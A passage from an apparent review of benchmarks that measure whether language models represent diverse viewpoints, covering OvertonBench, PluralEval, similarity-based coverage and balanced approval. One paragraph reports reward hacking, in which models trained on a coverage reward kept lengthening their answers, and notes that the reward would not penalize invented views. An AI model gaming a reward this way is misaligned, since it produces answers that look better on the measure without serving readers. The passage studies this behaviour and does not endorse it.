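The paper also lists the predicted score for each of the eight models. Ranking the models by those predictions alone gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. Much of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is seventh in the human ranking but first in the predicted one. Without it, the correlation is 0.68. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but the lower figure is more relevant because a developer using the judge to compare several new models would rely on predictions for all of them.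 Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend the judge for narrowing down candidates before a human study, but the evidence is weak even for that purpose.

### When the judge gets a different question

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to include several perspectives in each answer. They tested these models on OvertonBench's questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, but changed the judge's prompt. By their account, the original prompt has the judge assess whether a particular user would feel that the whole answer represents their view. The new prompt has it assess whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the user's, with instructions not to penalize an answer just for including others.

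Suppose someone wants to keep the current car-free streets, and an answer spends one clear paragraph on that view and three on arguments for expansion. The judge might give the answer a 2 under the original prompt, because most of it argues for something else, and a 4 under the new one. If the same happened for every group, the answer's score would rise from 0 to 1 without any change to its text.

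Fu and colleagues say that the new prompt changes the definition of representation, and they treat their results as an adjusted version of the benchmark. Their best trained model scored 0.428. A model of the same size that was only told to discuss several perspectives scored 0.337, and GPT-5.4 with that instruction scored 0.441. These scores can therefore be compared with each other, but not with the 0.35 to 0.41 that came from human ratings.

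The new question may be better suited to answers that present several views. OvertonBench's participants answered "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?", which people could interpret either way. Researchers could compare both judges' predictions with human ratings of answers that present several views to see which prompt is closer to people's interpretation.

Fu and colleagues' training method also shows how a coverage score can mislead. The models received a large reward for covering a reference list of perspectives and a smaller one for keeping their perspectives distinct. When Fu and colleagues removed the smaller reward, answers kept getting longer during training, which they describe as reward hacking. Neither reward penalizes an invented view that differs from the others. Adding a second invented view to the answer about car-free streets would leave coverage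 at 0.60 but lower the share of supported views from 0.75 to 0.60.

### Claims drawn from online discussions

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) checks what an answer states rather than how people feel about it. Its method, PluralEval, splits Reddit comments into single claims and groups claims that express the same opinion. A language-model judge then identifies which of those opinions a model's answer expresses. The researchers applied the method to about 1,200 discussions and calculated both ratios, which they call recall and precision. Models covered fewer opinions when the prompt revealed the user's beliefs, so a test that uses only neutral questions could overstate how many views users see.

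The judge agreed with human raters on 80% of 100 answer-opinion pairs. The pairs were split evenly between the two verdicts, so chance agreement was 50% and kappa was about 0.6. In most disagreements, the judge had accepted a claim on the same topic that made a slightly different point. Mundada and colleagues argue that this leniency doesn't affect comparisons between models because it applies to all of them. But it could favour models that write vaguely. A lenient judge might count "there are concerns about fairness" as a match for several opinions about fairness, while a precise sentence would match only one.

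*PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from online debates, found that language models overestimate the number of viewpoints in a text and misclassify concessions, which is another reason to check such judges. For example, a judge could count "Some people worry about access, but exemptions solve that" as a fair presentation of both views, even though it mentions the opposing view only to dismiss it.

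A peer reviewer asked Mundada and colleagues to show that people perceive answers with higher scores as more pluralistic. They replied that raters would need to know all the crowd's opinions to judge an answer's coverage. OvertonBench participants don't need to know other people's opinions because they judge only whether an answer represents their own view. Another reviewer pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male. A view that is common elsewhere but rare on Reddit could therefore be missing from the list.

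### Measuring coverage by similarity

In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) measure coverage without dividing texts into opinions. They turn human and model responses, such as suggested uses for a rope, into vectors and treat two responses as a match if their vectors are close enough.

| Human response | Matching model response |
|---|---|
| Lasso cattle | Lasso cattle |
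| Lasso cows and steer | Lasso cattle |
| Create a swing | Create a swing |
| Wear it as a belt | None |

The model's output also includes using the rope as a lash, which matches no human response. Coverage is therefore 3/4, and the share of model responses close to a human one is 2/3. But two of the covered human responses express the same idea, so coverage is 2/3 if we count ideas instead of responses.

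The framework's most useful feature is its human baseline. Yang and colleagues compared two equal-sized samples of people and found that the second covered about 89% of the uses for everyday objects that the first suggested. Five small open models averaged 35%. Without the baseline, we couldn't tell that the models fell far short of what people achieved. OvertonBench could add a similar baseline by having people write answers that try to cover every view, and having participants rate those too.

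Yang and colleagues also found a trade-off between the two ratios. When they made the models' word choices more random, average coverage of uses for objects rose from 21% to 50%, but the share of model responses close to a human one fell from 97% to 92%. That share was 90% for people, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the models had begun to produce nonsense.

All their tasks were creative, such as writing Harry Potter fan fiction. Applying the method to moral views would be harder because opposing views are often worded almost identically. Fu and colleagues had a related problem. Shared wording made different perspectives look alike, so they masked words from the question.

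### Whether adding a view always helps

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, object that OvertonBench's score always improves when an answer includes more perspectives. But adding one group's view may make another group like the answer less, and longer answers are harder to read.

The objection is correct for the score's formal definition but less convincing for scores based on human ratings. If adding an opposing view lowers a group's mean rating from 4.2 to 3.8, the answer no longer covers that group, and its score can fall. The objection applies better to PluralEval's coverage ratio, which can't fall when an answer adds a claim and keeps its existing ones. It also applies to the altered judge prompt, since that judge is supposed to ignore the effect Stray and colleagues describe.

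They propose a different aim, maximum equal approval. For each issue, researchers discard an answer if another answer gets more approval from one side and no less from the other. Of the remaining answers, they choose the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides. A refusal that both sides disliked equally would have no gap, but the first step would discard it if any other answer pleased both sides more.

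7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. The table shows average approval of GPT-5.4's answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Type of answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues. Each side liked it only slightly less than an answer that argued its own case. This is good evidence that people who disagree can approve of the same answer, but it doesn't show that the answer covered all the views people held. Stray and colleagues divided each issue into two sides, while OvertonBench found six groups on gun control alone, so an answer could win equal approval from two sides without mentioning the other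 positions.

### Feeling represented and being described accurately

Stray and colleagues also asked participants whether each answer was fair, whether it was biased, how well it summarized the issue and whether it included their own view. Responses to these questions correlated strongly with approval, and the researchers conclude that they all measure one underlying attitude.

That is a problem for OvertonBench, because its ratings of representation may largely measure how much people like an answer. Campbell and Fiske's schoolchildren may have made a similar mistake when they rated classmates they liked as both courteous and honest. In the study by Stray and colleagues, people also rated an answer arguing only their own side about as fair as a balanced one, so fairness ratings are a poor way to detect that an answer has left out the other side.

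People can feel unrepresented by an answer that states their view accurately because it states the opposing view just as well, or feel represented by a flattering answer that gets their reasons wrong. To check accuracy separately from whether people feel represented, researchers could show them only the passage about their own view and ask whether it gives their reasons correctly. They could also delete that passage from some copies of the full answer. If ratings of representation fall mainly among people who hold the deleted view, the ratings depend on the answer's content as well as on how much people like it overall.

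A company that wants users on every side to trust its model has good reason to measure whether those users feel represented. For a student who wants to understand a debate, accurate statements of each view matter more, even if some people who hold those views dislike the answer.

### Coverage and false balance

A coverage score is valid only if every view on the list belongs in the answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* counts an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Under the second condition, a popular factual mistake could count as reasonable. If 30% of people believed that a safe vaccine was dangerous, a model could raise its coverage by presenting their belief as a reasonable view.

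Stray and colleagues reduce the risk of false balance by choosing issues that depend on values, such as whether to support a carbon tax, instead of factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. Some participants still complained of false balance. One wrote about school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that argued their side.

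People who feel strongly about an issue may object to any fair statement of the other side, so these reactions don't show that the balance was false. Whether a view is reasonable depends on the arguments and evidence for it, so approval ratings can't establish that either. But researchers can include questions with only one reasonable answer and check that the model doesn't add a second, as Sorensen and colleagues did for Kaleido with 20 easy cases.

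Even when every view belongs in the answer, the space each one gets can mislead. An answer on gun control that gives one paragraph to each of the six groups' views could have full coverage, but a reader might conclude that the view held by 5% of people is as common as the one held by 61%. Stating how many people hold each view could prevent this. Researchers could test whether it does by asking readers to estimate the support for each view.
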